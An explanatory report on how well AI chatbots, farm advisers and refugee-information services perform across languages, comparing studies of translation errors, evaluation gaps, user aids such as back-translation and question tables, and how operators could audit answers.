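A chatbot's performance in English was a poor guide to how much it would lose in Spanish.

| Model | Complete in English | Complete in Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89% | 82% |
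| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84% | 60–64% |
| Grok 4.3 | 66% | About 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64% | About 50% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64% | 40% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 61% | 38% |

GPT-5.5 and Gemini were close in English, but Gemini lost about three times as many points in Spanish. An operator who compared them only in English would have had little reason to prefer either.

These rates aren't directly comparable with AI Answers' 95%. The researchers chose states with recent rule changes and disputes, where mistakes were more likely, while many of the Canadian questions were about routine matters such as signing in. They asked each question only once, and they reached five of the six models through APIs instead of the public apps. They also didn't examine whether any of the models used English internally, so the results can't show whether translation would have helped.

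The study suggests that AI Answers' scores could hide a difference between languages. If the analysts had counted only outdated and inaccurate answers as failures, English would have scored 88% and Spanish 82%, a gap of six points instead of 16. AI Answers' accuracy figure may be based on something closer to this looser standard, so its French answers could leave out more than its English ones even though the two languages score nearly the same.

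How people ask also affects what they learn. Utah asks for four identifying digits on mail ballots, but in 2026 officials can count a ballot without them by checking the signature. When the researchers asked directly about this rule, 10 of 12 answers mentioned the signature check. When they asked three broader questions about voting by mail, only nine of 36 answers mentioned the digits, and five of those nine left out the signature check. A service that tests itself with precise questions written by experts will probably get better answers than a person who doesn't know which rule to ask about.

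The language gap almost disappeared on the leading questions. The chatbots refuted the false or misleading claims in 91% of English answers and 89% of Spanish ones, as graded by a language model. De la Fuente and colleagues think extensive news coverage and fact-checking made past fraud claims easier to refute. But on these questions, one in six Spanish answers had no link, compared with about 3% of English ones, so Spanish speakers had less to check the answers against.

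Comparing several chatbots' answers wouldn't have caught every error. In Arizona, voters have five calendar days after an election to fix a problem with the signature on their ballot. Every model except Gemini gave the old deadline of five business days in at least one language, so a voter who checked with a second chatbot would probably have got the same wrong answer. For the election on 3 November 2026, the old rule would have put the last day at 10 November instead of 8 November.

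## Results from advice services for farmers and refugees

Many farmers and refugees who use AI advice services can't read the source language, and some can't read at all, whereas most people who tried Canada's AI Answers could probably read some English or French. Yet evaluators have mostly graded the answers in English or asked users whether they were satisfied. None of the services below has published a count of people harmed by a wrong answer.

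### Farm advice graded in English

The five farm services in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar, described earlier, were part of the Agricultural Information Exchange Platform (AIEP), a two-year programme that cost $4 million. Most of them search and draft in English, partly because the best farming manuals are in English. Collis and colleagues add that language models still perform poorly in languages with very little digital text. Translating questions into English and answers back lets a service use a model in the language it handles best, but it slows replies and adds software to maintain. Translation can't supply advice that the manuals lack, such as how to grow a crop they don't cover.

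To compare models, agronomists in Kenya and India prepared 114 questions with reference answers. They chose some questions themselves and took others from 28,896 that users had asked the services. They then graded several models' answers for correctness, completeness, relevance, clarity and practical use. All the models scored very highly, and the differences between them were not statistically significant.

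This is reassuring about the drafting step, but every question and answer was in English. No software had to transcribe or translate them, so errors such as a question about mushrooms becoming one about mosquitoes couldn't occur. The agronomists also found it hard to write questions with a single right answer. Good advice often depends on what grew in the field before, how much fertilizer the farmer has already used and what the farmer can afford, so an answer that is sound in general can be wrong for a particular plot.

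By April 2025, Digital Green, the non-profit behind FarmerChat, had 5,000 reviewed question-and-answer pairs for Bihar in English and Hindi, which could be used to test more of the route. Collis and colleagues don't report how any model scored on the Hindi pairs.

### Good transcripts and poor translations in Gikuyu

The programme's most detailed work on a low-resource language was in Gikuyu. Digital Green, the data company Karya and Gooey.AI, whose platform links speech, translation and language models, collected 275 hours of speech from more than 500 farmers, checked 76 hours and trained a speech recognition model. Collis, Kinyua and colleagues (2025), in *Disrupting agricultural advisory utilizing generative AI*, report that the model had a word error rate of 6%. FarmerChat's field recordings in other languages had rates several times higher, so the Gikuyu model might also make more errors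 on everyday calls.

The service then has to translate the transcript into English. A language model scored the combined result from 0 (nonsense) to 1 (perfect), with 0.4 for a translation that kept some of the meaning. The combination did much worse than the speech model had done alone.

The cause may be a mark above the vowels. Gikuyu uses a tilde, as in ũ and ĩ, but people and software sometimes write a bar instead, and the language has no standard spelling. The translation models produced very different English depending on which mark they received. An operator who tested the two models separately could therefore approve both and still have a service that mistranslates farmers' words.

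### What newer models changed

Gooey.AI has since tested newer models on recorded questions. In *Low-Resource Language Evaluations*, it reports that African speech models combined with GPT-5.1 or Gemini 3 reached 85% to 96% accuracy in Swahili, Gikuyu and Kinyarwanda in December 2025. Answers took 4 to 10 seconds. The new language models could often read these languages without a separate translator, which Gooey.AI says models couldn't do a few months earlier.

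Its 2026 tests used health questions in languages of Pakistan and Nigeria, and the scores were lower. The table shows the most accurate combination for four of the languages. The score, from 0 to 1, measures how closely an answer matched the meaning of an expert's answer.

| Language | Language model | Score | Seconds to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pashto | GPT-5.5 | About 0.71 | About 14 |
| Hausa | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.71 | About 16 |
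| Nigerian Fulfulde | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.59 | About 16 |
| Igbo | Kimi K3 | 0.55 | About 23 |

Answers can earn partial marks, so a score of 0.71 doesn't mean that 71% of them were right. In the weaker languages, scores depended heavily on the model. In Fulfulde, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.23, less than half the score of Gemini 3.7 Flash.

Gooey.AI has a language model compare the answers with expert answers written in English, because it considers automatic evaluation in African languages unreliable. The scores are therefore better evidence of whether a system understood a spoken question than of whether the caller heard a good answer in Igbo. Gooey.AI also sells the platform it tested, although it publishes its prompts and settings so others can repeat the tests.

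Removing the translation steps saved less time than builders had hoped. In *Building AI for Underrepresented Languages and Creators*, Gooey.AI reports that a spoken Swahili answer took an average of 6.3 seconds with translation in both directions and 5.99 seconds without. Saving a third of a second is a poor reason to give up an English draft that the operator can read, but Gooey.AI also found that accuracy improved in all three African languages, which is a better reason.

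### What satisfied farmers can tell an operator

In early 2025 the research firm 60 Decibels interviewed 824 farmers who had used the AIEP services. It asked how likely they were to recommend the service, on a scale from 0 to 10, and calculated

net promoter score = % of people answering 9 or 10 − % answering 0 to 6

The services averaged 60, compared with the firm's benchmarks of 26 for Kenya and 40 for Bihar. Women gave higher scores than men, which was encouraging for a programme designed partly to reach women.

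The farmers who took part were probably more likely than most to be satisfied with the service. Thirty percent had attended university or other higher education, and 78% had a smartphone. Many users whom the interviewers phoned didn't remember the service. Even among the participants, a third said the information wasn't easy to understand, and farmers with less education were more likely to say so. The survey can't show whether this was because the translation was poor or because the advice was too technical.

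A farmer can also be pleased with advice that is wrong. FarmerChat lets users rate each answer and report that it was incomplete or irrelevant, but they can report only the problems they notice. Collis and colleagues acknowledge that wrong advice can cause farmers serious material harm. They don't report how often this happened, or whether any service went back to a farmer to correct an answer. Some of the partners were preparing studies of the effect on harvests and incomes.

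### Kissan-Dost and the limits of a farmer's check

Farmers in the Pakistani trial had evidence from their own fields, which most users of a translated service lack. Kissan-Dost, the WhatsApp adviser, reads sensors that measure soil moisture, acidity and nutrients. It combines the readings with a weather forecast and passages from farming manuals, and tells the farmer which measurements it relied on.

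Ali and colleagues tested the chatbot on a sugarcane farm and a university vegetable plot in Punjab. Two managers and three field workers took part, and one worker left midway for health reasons. The trial lasted 90 days, but participants had the chatbot for only 15 days at each site. Before that, the researchers observed their normal work for 15 days, then gave them an Urdu dashboard with graphs of the sensor readings for another 15.

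Participants hardly used the dashboard, which showed them the evidence directly. One worker never opened it and said the numbers made no sense to him. But they used the chatbot almost every day. It explained the readings in words and could send voice notes, which mattered to a worker who described himself as illiterate. He could follow a spoken answer but could not have used a reference to a manual in any language.

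On the sugarcane farm, the chatbot said the soil was moist enough, and the manager put off watering. The researchers report that this advice matched the sensor data. But the chatbot had based its advice on the same data, so the match shows that it read the sensor correctly but not that waiting was good for the crop. The manager could at least have dug into the soil to see whether it was damp.

On the vegetable plot, the chatbot warned that the soil under the spinach was very acidic and suggested "lime or neem oil to increase pH." A worker called the advice "solid and correct." Lime does make soil less acidic, but neem oil is a pesticide and doesn't. The published extract is shortened, and the mistake could have come from the editing or from a translation. The worker had seen spots on the leaves, which made the warning believable, but he hadn't been able to try the remedy. Ali and colleagues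 count this episode as a confirmed diagnosis, which seems too generous.

The laboratory tests covered more questions but had a similar weakness, because no agronomist checked the answers. The researchers used software to create 99 questions about maize, sugarcane and spinach, and the four LLM judges rated more than 90% of the answers correct. On a separate measure of whether answers stayed within the retrieved documents, the system scored 87% for questions of medium difficulty and about 75% for the hardest. Ali and colleagues say the results indicate how the system performs under stress, not its verified accuracy in the field.

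They also used CometKiwi, the quality-scoring program described earlier, to score five models' translations into three languages. Higher scores are better, and the maximum is 1.

| Language | DeepSeek V3 | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen2-VL 72B | Mixtral 8x22B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urdu | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Sindhi | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Punjabi | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.51 | 0.49 |

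The most useful number in the table is the zero for Llama's Punjabi, which the researchers entered in place of the program's score. The Punjabi was accurate, but it was written in Gurmukhi, the script used in Indian Punjab. Punjabi speakers in Pakistan use Shahmukhi, which is based on the Persian alphabet, so the farmers couldn't have read it. An operator who relied on the software might have chosen Llama for its good Urdu and sent Punjabi farmers unreadable messages.

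These models date from 2024, and newer ones probably translate better. The scores also can't show whether a warning stayed as strong in translation, since CometKiwi was poor at detecting changes in certainty when Chechelnitsky and colleagues tested it. Ali and colleagues don't report any wrong advice that reached participants, or any correction sent afterwards.

### Signpost's staff as a safety check

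Refugees often ask about matters where a mistake is harder to undo than watering crops at the wrong time. The International Rescue Committee (IRC), an aid organisation, runs Signpost, which publishes local information for people in crises and connects them with social workers. Signpost has worked in about 30 countries and reached more than 20 million people since 2015. The social workers' personal replies helped people most, but the IRC couldn't hire enough staff to answer everyone, so it tried using AI to draft them.

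In the early pilots, about 75% of the drafts met the IRC's quality standards. Staff reviewed the drafts before anything went to a user. Without this review, about one in four answers would have been substandard.

The pilots also raised staff productivity by nearly 70%, though the IRC doesn't say whether this figure includes time spent reviewing. The gain weakens the argument that human review is too slow for a chat service, at least where staff already write the replies. For a service that has never employed anyone to answer questions, review would be a new cost.

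The IRC then built Signpost AI, a platform for making and testing AI agents with narrower jobs. Staff define each agent's role, what it may draw on, and its safety rules. The IRC wanted a system that could recognise its own limits, check its answers for safety, and reply directly only where it had proved reliable. It has piloted these agents in eight countries. In most of the work it describes, the agents support staff, but in some places they deal with users themselves.

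That order is sensible, but it moves part of the check from a person to software. If the agents still produced 25 poor drafts in 100 and the software caught 80% of them, five would still reach users. The IRC hasn't published a figure like the 75% for the newer agents, so it is impossible to tell how much better they are.

It also hasn't broken the 75% down by language or said what its standards cover. Signpost's staff may well have been able to read the users' languages, since many already talked with users. If so, the pilots included something close to bilingual review, and a breakdown by language would be some of the best evidence available on how often a translated draft needs fixing. The IRC says it is evaluating the agents for unintended effects, but its account contains no results on harm.

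### Refugees' questions in four languages

Respond Crisis Translation and the research group Taraaz had people who could read the languages compare AI answers in English with answers in Arabic, Farsi, Pashto or Sorani Kurdish. According to Taraaz's *Multilingual Humanitarian Response Eval (MHRE)* (2025), they started from 120 prompts based on what refugees and asylum seekers need to know, on subjects including health care, asylum procedures, school enrolment and digital surveillance. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mistral Small answered them.

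Eight linguists made 655 evaluations. They rated each pair of answers on six points:

- whether the person could act on the answer
- factual accuracy
- tone and empathy
- freedom from discrimination
- safety and privacy
- whether the model had refused or withheld information

Every model did better in English than in the other languages, where answers were less accurate, less specific to the person's situation and harder to act on. The gaps in accuracy and tone were largest for Sorani Kurdish and Pashto. Rebaz, one of the Kurdish linguists, reported that some Kurdish answers were "complete nonsense," which a user would notice. The linguists also found readable answers that could have put someone in danger.

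One prompt came from a person with chest pain, night sweats and weight loss who couldn't see a doctor because they had no immigration papers. These symptoms can indicate tuberculosis. The models listed herbal remedies in every Pashto, Arabic and Kurdish run. In English, Gemini sometimes declined to list them, warned that the symptoms were serious and advised getting medical care. A Pashto speaker who received the remedies from Gemini couldn't have known that it might have advised an English speaker to see a doctor.

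Some of the dangerous advice had little to do with translation. When a prompt asked how to enrol an undocumented child in school, a model advised contacting the local authorities, which could expose the family to detention. Both this advice and the answer that sent a political refugee to the Iranian embassy relied on the assumption that officials are there to help. The linguists often marked themselves unsure when they assessed fairness, but the LLM judge never did.

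The ratings of factual accuracy are the weakest part of the results. The linguists could search Google to check the names of charities, contact details and laws, but Taraaz warns that they didn't always do so fully. They also made fewer than half of the 1,440 comparisons possible with three models, 120 prompts and four languages. Respond Crisis Translation campaigns for more funding for human translators, so it has a stake in the outcome, but the dataset is public and others can check its ratings.

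The models answered directly in each language, so the evaluation didn't test a translate-retrieve-translate pipeline, although Respond Crisis Translation's article sometimes calls the answers translations. A pipeline that drafted in English might have kept Gemini's warning and delivered it in Pashto, if the warning was translated correctly. It would not have fixed the answer telling a refugee to go to the embassy if the English draft gave the same advice. Only evaluators received the answers, so the project could identify possible harm but had no actual harm to track.

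### One-way messages in Belgian asylum centres

Staff at asylum centres in Belgium often need to tell residents about house rules, repairs or a disrupted bus service. From 2023 to 2025, researchers at Ghent University worked on a tool for this with Fedasil, the federal agency that houses asylum seekers. As *MaTIAS* (De Wilde, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) describes, a staff member writes a message in Dutch, French or English, the translation system ModernMT puts it into each resident's language, and the resident receives it on WhatsApp.

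The messages go only one way. Staff use other language support when they need an answer from a resident, or when the matter is complex or sensitive. They are also told never to put personal data in a message.

This design removes most of the places where a pipeline can go wrong, because no software has to interpret a resident's question, choose a page or draft an answer. The only automatic step that can change the meaning is the last translation, and the person who wrote the message knows exactly what it should mean. Misunderstanding a notice about a broken boiler would also do a resident less harm than misunderstanding a deadline in an asylum case.

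*La traducció automàtica en centres d’acollida* (Macken, Fonteyne and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team compared translation systems before the trial, using automatic measures and expert ratings. In May and June 2025, 28 language experts assessed translations of 90 messages into 14 languages. The results in Tigrinya, Somali and Persian were below standard. The team then introduced the tool in seven centres, with training sessions in October and November 2025, and Tigrinya became one of the languages staff used most.

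In March 2026 the researchers had experts assess 40 messages from the trial in each of five languages, with one expert per language.

| Language | The expert's judgement |
|---|---|
| Arabic, Persian and Somali | Acceptable, but sometimes took effort to understand |
| Pashto | Too formal and far from how people speak |
| Tigrinya | Very poor, often losing the main point |

De Wilde and colleagues concluded that the Tigrinya wasn't good enough to use. The earlier evaluation had pointed to the problem, so during the trial Tigrinya speakers probably received messages that made little sense.

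This didn't show up in the feedback. Residents were very positive, and most found the system clear. But centre staff collected their comments, and people who depend on a centre for housing may not want to criticise its tools. There may also have been too few Tigrinya speakers to affect the overall results. Usage data showed that some registered residents hadn't read the messages at all, which is another reason for caution.

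Staff also liked the tool and found it easy to use, according to interviews with 13 of them and a survey of nine. They could judge its buttons and menus, but few knew enough Tigrinya to judge the messages. Because the tool lets staff save a message and send it again, one cheap improvement might be to have a Tigrinya translator approve the most common notices once and to send everything else another way.

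### Who measured what

The cases differ most in whether the grader could read what the user would read. The table leaves out Gooey.AI's later tests, which weren't part of a running service.

| Case | Who measured | In which language | Did they track harm or corrections? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIEP | Agronomists graded answers; 60 Decibels surveyed farmers | Answers in English; interviews in several languages | No figures on either |
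| Kissan-Dost | LLM judges and translation software; researchers interviewed the participants | Translations in Urdu, Punjabi and Sindhi; language of the graded answers not given | No figures on either |
| Signpost | The IRC | Not given | Staff reviewed early drafts before sending; no count of corrections or harm |
| Humanitarian evaluation | Eight linguists | English compared with Arabic, Farsi, Pashto and Sorani Kurdish | Possible harm only, because no refugees received the answers |
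| MaTIAS | Language experts; researchers surveyed staff | All 14 languages before the trial, five afterwards | Experts found bad translations after the trial; no record of harm or of corrections sent |

Signpost could most easily fill the gap in its evidence, because staff in the early pilots read every draft before it went out. The IRC could compare each draft with the reply staff sent, then sort the changes by language and seriousness. This would show how often drafts contained a wrong deadline or dangerous advice, and whether drafts for Pashto speakers needed more correction than those for Spanish speakers. MaTIAS can't produce such a record, because nobody reads its translations before the residents do.

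## What users can judge without the source language

When nobody checks a translation before it reaches the user, only the user can catch a mistake. In experiments, people who knew only one of the two languages could catch some mistakes with the right help. But participants in the most thorough of these experiments could read the original text, while the user of a translate-retrieve-translate pipeline can read only the translation.

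### Deciding whether to share a translation

Ki and colleagues studied 72 English speakers in the United States who knew little or no Spanish. Each participant saw 20 sentences of COVID-19 guidance in English, each with a Spanish translation, and decided whether the translation was safe to share with a neighbour or needed bilingual review first. Five bilingual annotators had judged ten of the translations safe and ten unsafe. Nine of the unsafe ones contained a planted error that changed the meaning.

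Participants judged each translation unaided, then again with one of four aids. Some saw coloured highlights on Spanish words that software had flagged as possible errors, some read a language model's short assessment, and others saw a back-translation or a question table of the kind described earlier.

The researchers counted correct decisions and also weighted them by confidence:

confidence-weighted accuracy = average of +c/5 for each correct decision and −c/5 for each wrong one

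Here c is the participant's confidence, from 1 to 5. A correct decision made with a confidence of 4 scores 0.8, and a wrong one scores −0.8. Someone who decided by tossing a coin would average about zero.

They also tracked how people changed their minds. Over-reliance is the share of decisions that went from right to wrong after people saw the aid. Under-reliance is the share that began wrong and stayed wrong. All other decisions count as appropriate reliance, which just means ending with the right answer.

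| Aid | Correct before | Correct after | Confidence-weighted accuracy, before and after | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error highlights | 59.3% | 64.7% | 0.16, 0.24 | 10.0% | 25.6% |
| Model's explanation | 63.4% | 69.3% | 0.23, 0.35 | 13.3% | 18.1% |
| Back-translation | 60.3% | 71.6% | 0.19, 0.39 | 7.2% | 21.1% |
| Question table | 65.9% | 76.5% | 0.28, 0.49 | 7.8% | 15.3% |

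People who used the question table finished with the highest accuracy, but they had also started with the highest. Back-translation raised accuracy slightly more, by 11.3 points compared with 10.6, and final accuracy didn't differ significantly between the two aids. Both raised accuracy about twice as much as the explanation or the highlights did, and the gain from highlights wasn't statistically significant.

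The results for unsafe translations matter most. Without help, participants approved 49% of them, which is no better than chance. They still approved 45% with highlights, 38% with back-translation, 32% with the explanation and 31% with the question table.

The explanation worked about as well as the table on these unsafe translations. It did worse overall because people who read it also rejected 29% of the good translations, compared with 15% for the table. A benefits service might accept the extra rejections, since a needless review takes a few minutes and a wrong deadline can leave someone without income. But the explanation also led people to abandon more correct decisions than any other aid did. One participant wrote of the explanation, "Gave me the answers. I don't know Spanish."

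People also found the table the least tiring, but the difference was tiny. They rated its mental burden at 4.00 out of 7, against 4.06 for both back-translation and the explanation.

### How software builds a question table

The tables come from a method that Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025) set out in *AskQE*. One of the sample sentences in the prompts reports that the World Health Organization (WHO) declared a pandemic on 11 March 2020. Suppose that a Spanish translation wrongly names "the government" instead of the WHO. The software would work as follows:

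1. A language model splits the English sentence into separate facts: the declaration came on 11 March 2020, and the WHO made it.
2. A second program discards any fact that the sentence doesn't support.
3. A language model turns the remaining facts into questions.
4. A translation system puts the Spanish back into English.
5. A language model answers every question twice, from the original sentence and from the back-translation.

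The questions below are the ones in the sample. The answers in the last column are invented to match the error.

| Question | Answer from the original | Answer from the back-translation |
|---|---|---|
| What was declared on 11 March 2020? | A pandemic | A pandemic |
| Who declared it a pandemic? | The WHO | The government |

The second row shows the mistake. But if the translation had changed March to May, the table might well not have shown it, because the date is in the question, not the answer. A model given a text about a declaration in May could still answer "a pandemic." A benefits service should make sure that each deadline and amount is the answer to a question in its table.

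Software can also score the table by averaging the similarity between the paired answers. With one matching pair and one that doesn't match at all, the score here would be (1 + 0) / 2, or 0.5. In the *AskQE* tests, planted errors that reversed or altered the meaning scored about 0.50 on average, and misspellings about 0.82. The gap was much narrower for natural errors in medical translations, where critical errors scored 0.69 and flaws that annotators rated neutral scored 0.74.

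The method also struggled when a translation changed only the strength of a word, such as "small" to "very small." This suggests it might miss a translation that leaves out "may."

### When the return translation repairs the mistake

Back-translation can hide an error because a translation system tends to produce the most usual wording in the target language. If a Spanish translation of an English sentence is slightly wrong, the most usual English wording may still be the original sentence. Oksanen (2026), in *INVAR-Agri*, cites the old example of "tit for tat." A word-for-word translation of the idiom may mean nothing to a foreign reader, but translating it back word for word restores perfect English.

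A good translation can also become garbled when it is translated back, and the person checking it then worries about an error that wasn't in the translation the reader saw. *M-GATE* (2026), a translation benchmark, acknowledges that the result of a round trip depends on the quality of translation in both directions.

The question table relies on back-translation, so it has the same weakness. Its developers expected a good system to hide few errors and, at worst, to add new ones. They used GPT-4 to check whether planted critical errors were still identifiable after back-translation. Averaged over five languages, about 10% of alterations, 12% of additions and 13% of omissions were no longer identifiable, and for omissions in Tagalog it was 17%.

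Training a back-translator on an organisation's own documents can make translation errors even harder to spot. Oksanen trained a small language model on one manufacturer's farm-machinery manuals and planted errors in translations into 24 languages. Many errors that showed in the untrained model's back-translations no longer showed in the trained model's, especially where "must" had become "should" or "may." The model's translation-quality scores rose at the same time.

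The likely reason is that manuals reuse the same passages. In the two test manuals, 69% and 42% of the passages also appeared word for word in the training manuals, so the model could learn the usual English wording and write that. Benefits pages reuse standard sentences too, so a back-translator trained on them might produce "you may qualify" whatever the Pashto means.

### What back-translation showed doctors

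Translation researchers had long criticised back-translation for hiding errors, but people kept using it. In *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation* (2023), Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues tested back-translation with 65 doctors who knew no Chinese. The doctors read 28 sentences from real emergency-department discharge instructions, along with Google's Chinese translations, and decided whether to give each translation to a patient.

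After judging every sentence unaided, 35 doctors saw back-translations and the other 30 saw a quality estimate, which was a software rating of whether the translation kept all, most or only some of the meaning. The quality estimate significantly improved confidence-weighted accuracy, while back-translation barely changed it. But back-translation was much better at exposing dangerous errors. The table shows the share of doctors who made the right decision about four of the sentences.

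| Subject of the sentence | Risk from the translation | With back-translation | With quality estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines for seizures | Life-threatening | 97% | 80% |
| Doses of two antibiotics | High | 94% | 53% |
| A drained knee | High | 91% | 37% |
| Drinking enough fluids | Moderate | 89% | 40% |

The quality estimates probably misled the doctors. Bilingual doctors had judged nine of the translations to carry at least a moderate risk, but the software rated seven of those nine as keeping all or most of the meaning. An English speaker could see from the back-translation alone that a dose made no sense.

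The translations and quality software are now old. Ki and colleagues later found that back-translation improved people's decisions overall, though it hadn't improved the doctors' decisions. Their planted errors may have been easier to see than Google's natural ones. A survey cited in *Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation* (2026) found that doctors were nonetheless taking up AI translation faster than any other use of AI it covered.

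### People who can read only the translation

The doctors and the English speakers all knew what the text was supposed to say. In *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied people who did not, a situation much closer to a pipeline. At a language museum in Washington, 452 visitors helped a fictional Spanish speaker find a lost item. They saw each of her messages in Spanish with an English translation and chose which of two photos showed the place she described.

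Two of the four translations each visitor saw contained planted errors. In one message, the writer said she had stepped on letters and signs from many languages, but the English translation began "Write letters and signs." The correct photo showed a floor with letters on it, and the wrong one showed handwritten sticky notes.

Visitors who knew no Spanish didn't rate any kind of faulty translation significantly worse than the correct ones. They even missed clumsy English that other English speakers had noticed when the researchers prepared the test. Only 63 visitors knew no Spanish, which may be too few to detect a modest ability to spot errors. But visitors with little or no Spanish chose the wrong photo more often when a translation was misleading, while fluent speakers didn't.

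Xiao and colleagues conclude that people relied on bad translations because they couldn't check them and had nothing else to go on, not because they felt sure of them. Having the Spanish original on the same screen didn't solve this.

A second experiment, reported in *Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (Han, Balepur and colleagues, 2026), gave 45 people English translations of French recordings and let them replace any sentence with a professional translation. A program then answered a question from the finished text. A correct answer earned up to 12 points, but every replacement reduced the reward. Participants lost six points if they missed an error that led to a wrong answer.

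One group got no further help, one saw a French transcript of the recording, and one saw highlights on suspected errors in the English.

| Aid | Correct answers, everyone | Average score, everyone | Correct answers, basic French | Average score, basic French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.6% | 46.9 | 63.8% | 39.6 |
| French transcript | 68.0% | 49.8 | 60.9% | 34.0 |
| Highlights | 70.0% | 38.5 | 68.8% | 41.8 |

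Highlights produced the most correct answers but the lowest overall score, because people asked for a professional translation of almost anything the software had marked. The transcript helped people with intermediate French but seems not to have helped those with basic French, though only six intermediate and four basic speakers saw it. The highlights were better than users could expect from a real service, because the software that made them had a correct English version of the recording.

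Participants generally got better at spotting errors over the 16 passages, but those with basic French improved little or not at all. All participants learned the result after each passage, whereas someone who gets a wrong deadline from a benefits assistant may not find out for weeks, if ever.

### Which aids work for a pipeline's users

The table applies the aids from the sharing experiment to the Pashto speaker who asks about unemployment insurance.

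| Aid | English speaker sharing a Spanish translation | Pashto speaker reading a Pashto answer |
|---|---|---|
| Error highlights | Sees marks on words they can't read | Sees marks on words they can read, but not what the English page says |
| Model's explanation | Reads it in English | Needs it in Pashto and can't check it against the page |
| Back-translation of the answer | Compares it with the English original | Gets English they can't read |
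| Question table | Compares two answers in English | Compares two answers in Pashto, one of which comes from another translation of the page |

Highlights become more useful, but back-translating the answer no longer helps. Ki and colleagues acknowledge this and propose a version of the question table for such readers, but they haven't tested it. Translating the page with a different system would make the same mistake less likely to appear in both columns.

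Back-translation still works for one text, the user's own question. In the earlier pipeline formula's notation, the user would compare q with T₂(T₁(q)), the question translated into English and back into Pashto. If "I have lost my job" had become "I gave up my job," the user would read in Pashto that they had resigned and could correct the error before the search began. But this comparison can't check the answer, because it doesn't show the user what the official page says.

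### Four aids a service could offer

None of these experiments used a working pipeline, so they give only indirect evidence about what would help its users.

| Aid | Closest test with users | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Confirming the question | Zouhar and colleagues: people saw back-translations of messages they had written | More confidence, no better translations |
| Showing the cited passage in both languages | Xiao and colleagues: the original beside its translation | People with no Spanish still missed the errors |
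| Marking doubtful numbers | Ki and colleagues, Han and colleagues: highlights on any suspected error | Little help on text people couldn't read; more correct answers but needless requests on text they could |
| Offering a human contact | Han and colleagues: requests for a professional translation | People with basic French hardly learned when to ask |

The first row refers to *Backtranslation Feedback Improves User Confidence in MT, Not Quality* (Zouhar, Novák and colleagues, 2021). In the study, 52 English speakers wrote requests for web forms, such as a special request to a hotel, and software translated them into Czech or Estonian. Participants rated their confidence at 4.15 out of 5 when back-translation was the only aid, and at 2.84 when the only aid was highlights on suspect words. Native speakers rated the two sets of translations almost the same overall, at 4.24 and 4.13.

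A Pashto speaker who confirms a question could therefore feel safer than they should. Most translations in that experiment were good, which left people little to fix, so confirmation might help more in a language with worse translation. Confirmation would also work better if it asked about the detail that decides the case. A bilingual person could write the labels for two buttons once, "I was dismissed" and "I resigned," so that the user's choice would need no machine translation. The buttons must be easy to notice, since some users of Canada's AI Answers never scrolled far enough to see its clarifying questions.

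Showing the cited passage in both languages could also reveal a condition that the draft answer left out, because the Pashto version would be translated from the official page and not from the draft. If "may" appeared in the passage but not in the answer, the user would have a reason to ask about it, even though they couldn't tell which text was right. For a page that many people need, an operator could have a person translate the key passages in advance. The English original is still worth including because the user can show it to a relative or an official who reads English.

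Numbers are the easiest detail to compare across languages. Someone who reads no English may still recognise "30" in an English sentence and notice that the Pashto answer gives 90. A service could mark corresponding figures in both texts and warn the user when it detects a difference. Comparing figures wouldn't reveal that "within 30 days" had become "after 30 days." When the highlighting tool in the sharing experiment had nothing to mark, it announced that it had found no errors. A service shouldn't do this, because users could easily take the message as approval.

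Any warning needs to come with something the user can do. The museum visitors had no other source of help, but a benefits office can offer a phone number and an interpreter. If the number appears only when users ask for it, those who notice nothing wrong will never call. It is safer to show the number, with a link to the English passage, alongside every answer that contains a deadline, an amount or a decision about who qualifies. The official who answers can then read the rule and tell the caller, through the interpreter, how many days they have.

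## How answers can be audited on users' behalf

A phone number helps people who doubt an answer, but most people who get a wrong deadline have no reason to doubt it. Someone else has to look for these errors by auditing a sample of the answers a service has already given. English-speaking staff can easily audit the English questions and drafts, but they will miss errors made in translating the question into English or the answer back into the user's language.

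### What an English-only audit misses

Suppose the steps of a translate-retrieve-translate pipeline succeed at these invented rates.

| Step | Success rate | Can an English-only auditor see a failure? |
|---|---|---|
| Translating the question | 0.97 | No |
| Retrieving the right passage | 0.90 | Yes |
| Drafting the answer | 0.95 | Yes |
| Translating the answer | 0.97 | No |

A user gets a sound answer if all four steps succeed:

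0.97 × 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.97 = 0.804, or about 80%

An auditor who reads only the translated question and the English draft can judge only retrieval and drafting:

0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855, or about 86%

Out of 1,000 users, about 50 would get a bad answer that the auditor counted as good. The auditor would miss more bad answers in languages that software translates badly. If each translation succeeded only 85% of the time, about 62% of users would get a sound answer, but the auditor would still record 86% of answers as sound.

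Multiplying the rates assumes that the steps fail independently. Failures often fall on the same questions, because a message full of local words is hard to translate in both directions. If the failures overlapped as much as possible, they would all fall on the 10% of questions where retrieval fails, and 90% of users would get a sound answer. If they never overlapped, 79% would. Multiplying also leaves out cases where a later step repairs an earlier mistake. An operator therefore can't calculate what users receive from separate scores for each step. It has to compare the answers users read with the official pages.

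### An audit, step by step

The operator first needs to store every text in the chain: the voice note or typed question, the transcript, the English question, the retrieved passages, the draft and the answer the user saw or heard. It should also record the date and the version of each model.

Official pages change, so the record needs a copy of the passage as it read when the answer was given. Nguyen, Adila and colleagues (2026) kept a digital fingerprint of each file they translated for *SEATauBench*, a test of AI agents in five languages used in Southeast Asia. If someone edits the file, the fingerprint no longer matches. An operator could fingerprint official pages in the same way.

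Asking the question again is a poor substitute for a stored answer, because the system may reply differently. In the English part of *SEATauBench*, the share of tasks that agents completed in all three attempts was about two-thirds of the share they completed in a single attempt.

Stored questions can reveal an illness or an asylum claim. Reza, Maria and colleagues (2026) removed names, phone numbers and locations from farmers' questions before using them to test *KrishokTech*, an AI farm adviser for Bengali speakers. A benefits service should remove at least these details and limit who can open the records.

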